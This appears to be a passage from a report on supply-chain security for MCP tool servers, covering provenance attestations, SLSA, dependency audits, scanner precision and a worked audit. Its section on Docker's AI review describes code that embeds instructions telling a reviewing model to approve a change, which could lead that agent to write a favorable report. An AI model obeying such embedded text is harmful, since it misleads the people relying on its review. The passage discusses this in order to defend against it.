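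The check on the second and third rows works only if earlier releases had attestations, because otherwise a missing one is normal. Node.js Security reports that the malicious version of debug did not match the code on GitHub, the kind of mismatch provenance is meant to expose.

LiteLLM's users could not have relied on attestations in March 2026. The project built its releases on CircleCI, which PyPI does not accept for trusted publishing, so it published with a permanent token. It has since adopted trusted publishing through GitHub Actions. If someone now steals a token and uploads a release by hand, the missing attestation will be a warning sign.

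That sign is useful only if someone checks for it. `npm audit signatures` is a separate command, and a host that starts a server with npx does not run it. PyPI reasonably describes attestations as a way for users to notice an unusual release and examine it more closely. They would be more useful to people who install tool servers if launchers refused a release that lacked the attestation earlier releases had.

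Provenance also helps against dependency confusion, as SLSA points out. Northpier could require every copy of `northpier-login` to have an attestation from its own repository. An attacker who publishes version 99.0.0 on the public registry cannot produce that attestation.

A provenance record can also help after an attack. The attestation for the malicious dforge-mcp release is still in Sigstore's public log and identifies the commit to investigate. The developer of postmark-mcp could delete the evidence from npm, so researchers had to rely on copies they had saved.

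### What the defenders of provenance say

SLSA, which sets the standard that npm's attestations follow, accepts that valid provenance did not protect TanStack's users. Its defense is that the build service fell short. SLSA has several levels of assurance for builds, and some reports, including VentureBeat's, said that the malicious packages had reached Level 3. SLSA replies that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and a signed attestation. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that:

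- one build cannot put false entries into a cache that another build uses
- a build cannot reach the service's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance
- one build cannot influence the environment of a later one

The TanStack attack broke all three rules, so SLSA is right that a Level 3 build service would have stopped it. But users may see a valid signature whether or not the build service meets Level 3. Even the security companies that reported Level 3 apparently misread the level.

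SLSA Level 3 would not have stopped the dforge-mcp release, because an isolated service would still have built the attacker's commit and signed an accurate attestation. SLSA acknowledges this limit and leaves users responsible for judging the source. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* quotes the security company StepSecurity as saying that provenance only confirms which build pipeline produced a package.

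SLSA suggests several additions. They differ in which of the two attacks they would have caught:

| Addition | TanStack | dforge-mcp |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that somebody reviewed each source change | No, the attacker's code never entered the main branch | Yes, if users required a review by a second person |
| An alert when a failed build publishes a package | Yes, both builds had failed | Probably not, since the attacker had set the workflow up to publish |
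| An independent rebuild from the same source | Yes, the rebuilt package would differ | No, the source itself was malicious |

Of these measures, evidence of review works best against attacks on source code. It suits large projects better than tool servers, though, because a server with one developer has no second person to review changes. Independent rebuilds are hard because two untampered builds of the same source often differ in small details, such as dates, unless the developers have made the build reproducible.

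### Changes at GitHub and npm

GitHub (2026) has changed several defaults since the TanStack attack. In June 2026 it stopped less trusted workflows from writing to the cache that other workflows use, which blocks the second step of that attack. It also made it harder for workflows to accidentally run code from an outsider's proposal. These changes require no work from most maintainers, so they will probably protect more projects than an optional standard would. However, the malicious releases of August and September still had valid attestations, so the changes did not end the problem.

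Staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026, addresses both attacks more directly. The automated build can only submit a release, and npm holds it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. Neither a stolen identity token nor write access to the source code is then enough to publish. In the TanStack attack, npm would have held the attacker's 84 versions for approval, and the maintainers would have had good reason to investigate them.

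The feature is optional and does not protect against every theft. Someone who phishes a maintainer's password and second factor, as happened to Junon, could also approve the release. A maintainer who approves releases out of habit may let a malicious one through, especially if it arrives when they expect a real one.

Staged publishing also does not stop a hostile author. The developer of postmark-mcp could have put the extra line in a public repository, built the package with GitHub Actions, obtained a valid attestation and approved the release with a security key. To detect the attack, users would have had to read the code or notice that the repository did not belong to Postmark.

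## What a dependency audit can check

A dependency audit examines the packages a program installs, so that somebody can decide whether to run the program, change it or drop it. The audit asks several separate questions, and a good answer to one is weak evidence about the rest. For example, TanStack's malicious releases had valid attestations, and the abandoned SQLite server had no recorded vulnerabilities.

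| Question | Method | Cost | What a clean result establishes | When it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which packages run? | List the installed tree | Minutes | These versions were on the machine that day | At the next rebuild |
| Which have known flaws? | Match the list against advisories | Seconds | Nobody had published a matching advisory | Within a day |
| Who can publish them? | Read registry records and check email domains | Hours | No public sign of an exposed account | When a domain lapses or a maintainer joins |
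| Does anyone maintain them? | Look for recent replies from a person | Hours, or days if the auditor writes to authors | Somebody was answering recently | Within months |
| Do the installed files match the reviewed ones? | Compare hashes | Minutes | The files are identical | At the next update |
| What does the code do? | Scan it, read it and run it | Hours to weeks | The reviewers noticed nothing harmful | When any of the code changes |

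The costs and lifetimes are rough estimates for a server with several dozen packages.

### Listing the packages

The other five questions depend on the list of packages. Auditors usually record it as an SBOM (software bill of materials), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An SBOM gives each package's name and version, often with its hash and license, and can record which packages depend on which others. The two common formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, and the command `npm sbom` can produce either.

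An SBOM made from the developer's lock file describes the dependency tree that the developer tested. npx and uvx ignore that lock file, so Ana needs an SBOM made from the folder where her launcher installed `harbor-tides`. That SBOM can still be incomplete. If the developer of `tide-client` copies the thirty lines of `retry-lite` into their own package, the copy has no entry in the SBOM. Code that a program downloads after it starts doesn't appear either.

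An organization also has to find its tool servers before it can list their packages. Majeed and colleagues point out that hosts have no standard configuration file for a scanner to read. Among hosts that list their servers in a file, 30.7% name it `mcp.json` and 12.8% name it `mcp_servers.json`. A search for any file with "mcp" in its name would find 69.1% of these files, which covers about 59% of all hosts in the study. Another 14.8% of hosts keep the list only in a database. A few hard-code the server's address or take it from the command line, so there is no configuration to scan.

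This matters most to a company that doesn't know which hosts its employees use. A company that allows only two or three hosts can look up where each one keeps its list. Recording the programs those hosts start would also reveal local servers that aren't listed in any file.

For a remote server, the user's inventory can list only the web address. The operator may supply an SBOM, but the user cannot confirm that the operator runs those packages or will keep running them. The user also cannot find out from outside who can install new code on the operator's machines.

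The user can save the server's list of tools and compare it later. The MCP registry can't help with this because it doesn't record tool definitions, and Kraishan found none in its 72,606 version records. A changed list would show that the operator had altered something, but a package can steal access tokens without altering the tools, so an unchanged list would show very little. Auditing a remote server therefore mostly means checking its operator: who owns the domain, how long they have owned it, and whether they have promised in a contract to report a breach.

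### Matching the list against advisories

A security advisory is a public notice that names a package, the affected versions and the fixed version, if there is one. Tools such as `npm audit` and `pip-audit` compare a dependency tree with a database of these notices. The check takes few resources, so it is reasonable to run it every night, as Corelight's team does.

General vulnerability databases cover MCP servers that developers publish as packages, though there may be no database dedicated to them. Majeed and colleagues write that MCP servers have no vulnerability database, but an earlier study collected 53 flaws in 45 servers, partly from the US National Vulnerability Database. Coverage is poorer for remote servers, which have no package name or version to look up.

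A clean result means only that nobody has published a matching notice. This gap is most serious for malicious packages, because attackers try to keep them from being reported.

The MALFEX campaign is a recent example. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers have published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023. *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) adds that advisories did not cover some of them. Running `npm audit` would not have flagged those packages.

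The download figure is less alarming than it looks because it averages 5,000 per package, some of the downloads were by scanners and mirrors, and the malware runs only on Windows. The attackers may also have published some packages long after the start date, so not every package necessarily went unnoticed for three years. Still, a seven-day minimum release age would not stop a package that nobody reports for months.

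PkgRadar's *Flagged-first week 2026-W35* (2026) provides some evidence on how far advisories usually lag. The company says it caught 216 malicious packages on npm and PyPI in one week in late August, and flagged 51% of them before a public advisory appeared. The median lead was one day and the longest was 48 days. PkgRadar sells scanning, and its figures seem inconsistent because it attributes the week's most common warning sign to 6,458 packages, about thirty times the number it caught. It is still believable that most advisories arrive quickly and a few take weeks.

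An advisory can also be too narrow. npm usually responds to malware by issuing a notice for one version of one package and removing that version. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, argues that this suits only one-off malware. In the PolinRider campaign, which the site attributes to North Korea, attackers infected the computers of legitimate maintainers, so the attackers could still publish new malicious releases after one was removed. An auditor who finds a malicious release in a dependency tree should therefore check everything else from the same publisher, including packages without an advisory.

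Malware removed from one registry may remain in another. *Hijacked npm Packages Use Novel VSCode Autorun and Blockchain Dead Drops* (Korolevski and Benamou, 2026) describes two hijacked npm packages that npm has since removed. After that report, Nextron Research found the same malware in 16 Go packages. Some were still available, apparently years after the malicious change. That estimate relies on commit dates, which an attacker can falsify, but these packages were certainly still online after npm had removed its two.

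### Publishers, maintenance and file hashes

An auditor lists the accounts that can publish each package and checks them for long periods of inactivity and re-registered email domains, the two warning signs in the node-ipc case. MCPInspect, Li and Gao's tool for examining servers before installation, automates a similar check for abandoned GitHub names. Public records do not show whether somebody has stolen a publishing token.

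Checking maintenance is slower, because an auditor has to read through bug reports to find a person's recent replies. At five minutes per package, a tree of 60 takes five hours. The auditor can save time by skipping tiny helpers like `retry-lite`, which are easy to copy.

Comparing hashes is the most conclusive check in the audit, as long as the reviewer read the files from the package registry. The source on GitHub may differ from those files, as it did for node-ipc, and many packages have no attestation linking the published files to their source.

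People who don't audit a server's dependencies often judge the server by its popularity. Kraishan tested whether GitHub stars predict serious scanner findings in a server's own code. Among servers of the same size and age, the odds of a serious finding were about a fifth as high for one with 1,000 stars as for one with none. Without those adjustments, stars and findings were unrelated, because popular servers tend to have more code. The unadjusted result is more useful for choosing a server, since users have to install it at its actual size. Serious findings were somewhat less common in the most popular tenth of servers, at 7.5% against 11.1% overall. Stars are even less informative about a server's dependencies. The packages debug and chalk were among the most popular on npm when an attacker took them over.

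### How often a scanner is right

Reading a whole dependency tree takes weeks, so auditors usually start with a scanner that searches for suspicious patterns. A scanner's value depends largely on its precision, the share of its warnings that are real.

Kraishan measured precision by drawing 42 findings from each of seven classes in the MCP registry census and judging them by hand. The scanner found no cases in the eighth class.

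| Class of finding | Real, out of 42 | Precision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpinned dependency | 39 | 0.93 | 0.81 to 0.98 |
| Forwarding a caller's access token | 33 | 0.79 | 0.64 to 0.88 |
| Open to the network without a login | 30 | 0.71 | 0.56 to 0.83 |
| Fetching unchecked web addresses | 30 | 0.71 | 0.56 to 0.83 |
| Careless handling of secrets | 16 | 0.38 | 0.25 to 0.53 |
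| Excessive permissions | 10 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.39 |
| Command injection | 7 | 0.17 | 0.08 to 0.31 |

The scanner works best for checks that require only the text itself, such as whether a manifest limits a dependency's version.

The difference changes what a count of warnings means. The scanner flagged 425 servers for unpinned dependencies and 152 for command injection. Multiplying by the precision gives the expected number of real cases:

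$$425 \times \tfrac{39}{42} \approx 395 \qquad\qquad 152 \times \tfrac{7}{42} \approx 25$$

Kraishan's confidence intervals are about 345 to 415 for real unpinned dependencies and 13 to 46 for real command injections. If checking a warning takes 15 minutes, a reviewer spends about 16 minutes for each real unpinned dependency and an hour and a half for each real command injection. Kraishan reasonably suggests that developers let warnings in the precise classes block a release automatically, and run the imprecise ones through a second tool that traces the data before a person reviews them.

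Precision doesn't measure what a scanner misses. Kraishan also read 120 files without any warnings and found real problems in two of them (1.7%). Kraishan calls this rate small and reports that the scanner caught 94% to 100% of the problems in the hand-checked sample, but that sample had more than twice as many flagged files as unflagged ones, whereas about 98% of files in the census are unflagged. If the 120 files are typical, about 4,100 of the roughly 244,000 unflagged files have a problem that the scanner missed. Perhaps 2,600 of the scanner's 4,719 findings were real, so it may well have missed more problems than it found.

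The estimate is based on only two misses, so it is very uncertain, with an interval from about 1,200 to 14,000 files. Both misses involved forwarded access tokens, so they don't show that the scanner overlooks unpinned dependencies. Still, a server that gets no warnings from this scanner has passed only a fairly weak test.

### The 833 servers flagged by MCPInspect

Li and Gao used a more careful method and got much higher precision. Their tool, MCPInspect, downloads a server's code and runs Semgrep, a scanner that analyzes a program's structure, with its default rules. It then finds the code that implements the server's tools and checks whether each reported flaw is in that code. The location matters because an AI model can pass an attacker's text to a tool but usually can't reach the rest of the program.

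The tool flagged 833 servers in data from June and July 2025: 377 on mcp.so, 157 on Pulse MCP, 151 on MCP Store and 148 on MCP Market. Li and Gao call these servers vulnerable, but they reviewed only 41 by hand, all from mcp.so. They counted a flaw as real if a tool's input went into a dangerous operation with no check. By that standard, 37 were real and four were false alarms, a precision of 90%.

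A sample of 41 gives a 95% interval of roughly 77% to 96%. If the other three marketplaces are like mcp.so, about 750 of the 833 warnings are real. The number of distinct servers is probably lower, because the total combines four marketplaces and some of their links lead to the same repository. Li and Gao read the code but did not attack the servers, so their description of these flaws as "exploitable" goes slightly beyond the evidence.

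MCPInspect's precision is 90%, compared with Kraishan's 17% for command injection, for several reasons. MCPInspect ignores flaws outside the tools, which removes many false alarms, and its 41 cases include other kinds of flaw. Kraishan also counted every doubtful case as a false alarm, which lowers the 17% figure. Rates of vulnerable servers from different scanners are therefore hard to compare unless each study reports its precision.

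Neither study audits dependencies. Kraishan's scanner read the servers' repositories, and MCPInspect follows only imports that lead to other files in the same project, so neither covers `retry-lite` or anything else from npm. In Bindfort's small audit, 69 of 70 findings were in the installed dependency trees, which suggests that scans like these can miss most of the problems.

### Harmful code that is not in the source files

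A reviewer who reads every JavaScript file in a dependency tree but nothing else will miss code that attackers put in other files. *MALFEX* (Claessens, 2026) describes a malicious file from that campaign that was disguised as a PNG image, and other PNG images with encrypted data hidden inside them. The malware that Korolevski and Benamou analyzed used a fake font file. Checking that each image or font is what its name suggests takes little extra work, but hidden data in a genuine image is much harder to spot.

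A package may not contain the main part of the malware. CloudSEK describes forty packages from August 2026 whose names were misspellings of popular libraries such as chalk and axios. Their install script only examined the machine, reported to the attacker and, on Windows, went on to the next stage. The code that stole from the victim was never on npm. Mascellino (2026), in *Six npm Packages Read C2 Addresses From Ethereum Wallet*, reports a related method in which packages looked up the attacker's server address in a cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker can then change the address without publishing a new version, so a list of known bad addresses soon becomes useless.

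Microsoft (2026) analyzed a July compromise of AsyncAPI packages in which the malicious code ran when a program loaded the package, as in node-ipc. The code started a background process and downloaded more code from IPFS, a public file-sharing network. The credential-stealing modules were switched off, but the attacker could have turned them on later, and no review of the package could have predicted whether that would happen.

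Review is still useful in these cases. A reviewer can't tell what a later download will contain, but can reject a helper for retrying requests if it reads a cryptocurrency wallet, because it has no need to. This judgment is harder for tool servers, because most of them exist to contact outside services.

Auditors can also run the server in an isolated container with fake credentials and record which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. This takes an hour or two and catches code that acts immediately, but it often misses code that waits or checks its environment first. In CloudSEK's case, a test on an ordinary Linux machine would have recorded the code's report to the attacker but not the theft.

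### AI review in Docker's catalog

AI models can read far more code than people can, and Docker has built them into the way it updates its catalog of MCP servers. Docker (2025), which makes software for running programs in containers, explains the process:

1. Each server that Docker builds has a pin to one exact commit in its source repository. Docker uses commits because a developer can move a version tag to different code.
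2. Every night an automated job looks for newer commits and proposes an update for each server that has one.
3. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, read the changes, write a report and assign a risk label.
4. A critical finding blocks the update. Lesser findings produce a warning or nothing.
5. A person makes the final decision.

A review of a pinned commit stays valid because the commit can never change, but the review covers the dependencies less well. If `tide-client` moves to a new version of `retry-lite`, the reviewers may see a new version number in a lock file, but the new code is in a different repository. Docker describes reviewing the servers' own repositories and doesn't mention the packages they install.

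The code under review can also contain instructions for the model reviewing it, such as a comment to approve the change. Docker therefore treats its own agents as untrusted. They work on a read-only copy of the code with no internet access, and Docker keeps its passwords and keys outside their container. This limits the damage a manipulated agent can do, but the agent can still write a favorable report. The person at the end of the process is the only safeguard against that, and Docker intends to approve most updates automatically once it has tuned the system.

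By December 2025 the agents had found no malicious code but several real flaws, which Docker describes as logic errors with security implications. The flaws are good evidence that the reviews are worth doing. We still know very little about how well the agents detect malicious code, because the catalog may not have contained any. Docker doesn't report how many changes the agents reviewed or how often they raised false alarms.

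Measured detection rates for AI review of tool servers are hard to find, although a test would be simple to run. Docker could mix known malicious changes, such as the one line added to postmark-mcp, into its ordinary updates and count how many its agents catch. If they caught all 20 of 20 such changes, we could be 95% confident that their true detection rate is at least 86%, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. The test would also need some newly written attacks, because a model may recognize the famous ones from its training data.

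False alarms would matter just as much. Suppose one update in 10,000 is malicious, and the agents catch 95% of malicious updates but wrongly block 2% of harmless ones (all three figures are invented). In 10,000 updates, they would block about 200 harmless ones and one malicious one. A person who sees 200 false alarms for every real one may start approving blocked updates without reading the alerts. Docker says it has told its agents to be extra pedantic, which probably catches more flaws but also causes more false alarms.

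AI review is still the most promising way to read a whole dependency tree, because most users' trees would otherwise go unread. Models have also improved a lot since Docker described its system. Until someone measures how well they do this task, users should treat a clean AI review as one more reason for confidence, keep the tree frozen and limit the server's permissions.

### When to repeat an audit

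An audit describes a server's dependencies only as they were on the day it was run. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) measured how soon entries in the official MCP registry change, using 120 snapshots covering 19,099 servers, taken over 89 days from April to July 2026. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries had changed in some way, and 3.3% had a new description.

A simple calculation from the daily rate gives a much higher figure. On a typical day 1.47% of entries changed. If each change fell on a random server, the share changed after 30 days would be

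$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{30} \approx 0.36,$$

or three times the measured share. The calculation fails because the same servers change again and again. Three quarters of the servers never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes.

Bharti found that rechecking the active servers first works badly. An auditor who rechecked the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Few servers had any earlier description changes, and about half of the servers that changed were new arrivals with no history.

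Bharti recommends storing a hash of what the auditor examined and repeating the check as soon as the hash changes, with a regular sweep of the whole catalog as a backstop. For descriptions, this would have required about 39 repeat checks a day across the registry, plus 2,700 a day for a weekly sweep.

Bharti runs a scanner that judges these descriptions and has since adopted this method, so Bharti has a stake in the recommendation. But the scanner's records support it. Of 18,543 current verdicts, 747 (4%) applied to text that was no longer published. About half of those were out of date from the start, because the scanner had been reading an old copy of the registry. Only 13 of the 747 had passed their expiry date, so expiry dates alone would have caught almost none of them. Bharti has not released the verdicts, so outsiders can check only the figures on the registry itself.

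The percentages give little indication of how soon a dependency audit goes stale. A registry description is at most 100 characters long, and entries don't list dependencies. The method is much more reusable than the numbers, because a lock file already contains a hash for each package. An auditor can use new hashes to identify exactly which packages to examine again.

### An audit of a server with 60 packages

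Suppose Ana wants to use `harbor-tides` on her work laptop, and her employer asks for an audit first. The results below are invented.

She first installs the server once from a lock file with hashes and changes the host's configuration to start the installed program instead of npx. The SBOM lists 60 packages: the server, 5 direct dependencies and 54 transitive ones. All 60 match their recorded hashes. These steps take half an hour.

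`npm audit` reports three advisories. The first concerns the package that reads replies from the tide service, so an attacker who controlled that service could exploit the flaw. Ana installs the fixed version and updates the lock file. The second concerns a small web server that `harbor-tides` never starts, so she leaves it alone and writes down why. The third affects a date library, but only if it receives text from an untrusted source, and she can't tell whether `tide-client` ever passes it any.

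Twenty-eight npm accounts can publish the packages. One has been inactive for four years, and somebody re-registered its email domain last spring. Ana reports this to npm and to the other maintainer of that account's package. She cannot find out which of the 28 accounts have two-factor authentication enabled.

For 45 packages, a person has answered a report or published a release in the past year. Twelve more are small helpers like `retry-lite` with no open reports. The other three have security questions that nobody has answered for over a year, so Ana asks the developer of `harbor-tides` to replace those three packages.

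Reading the code takes the most time. The tree has 150,000 lines, and one person reading 400 lines an hour would need more than nine working weeks. Ana spends two days reading the server and the least-used packages, and has an AI model read everything, including the images. A pattern scanner gives 18 warnings of command injection. At Kraishan's precision, about three should be real, although that figure comes from servers and could differ for libraries. She checks all 18 in an afternoon and finds two real flaws, both in functions that `harbor-tides` does not call. Finally, she runs the server for a day in a container with a fake `TIDE_API_KEY`, and it contacts only the tide service.

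| Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Which packages are installed? | 60, at recorded versions | Settled |
| Are they the files in the lock file? | Yes, all 60 | Settled |
| Do they have published advisories? | Three on the day of the audit | Settled for that day |
| Do the known flaws affect this server? | One did, one does not, one is unclear | Partly settled |
| Who can publish new versions? | 28 accounts, one of them suspicious | Partly settled |
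| Would anyone fix a new flaw? | Probably for 45 packages, unlikely for three | Partly settled |
| Does the installed code do anything harmful? | Nobody found anything | Partly settled |
| Are the maintainers' accounts secure? | No public evidence | Beyond reach |
| Are there flaws that nobody has found? | Almost certainly, but not known where | Beyond reach |
| Will a future release be malicious? | Unknown | Beyond reach |
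| What software does the tide service run? | Only its operator knows | Beyond reach |

The audit has taken Ana most of a week, which is reasonable for a server that a whole company will use but far too long for one that handles one person's sailing notes. A private user could stop after the first hour, having frozen the dependency tree and set up a nightly check for security advisories, and run the server in a sandbox instead of reading its code.

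Keeping the audit current takes much less work than doing the first one. If the next update changes three packages, Ana has to examine only those three. If she had left `npx -y harbor-tides` in the configuration, she would have had no fixed dependency tree to update. Corelight's server ran with 15 different sets of packages in five weeks. At that rate, the audit that took her a week would have been accurate for two or three days.
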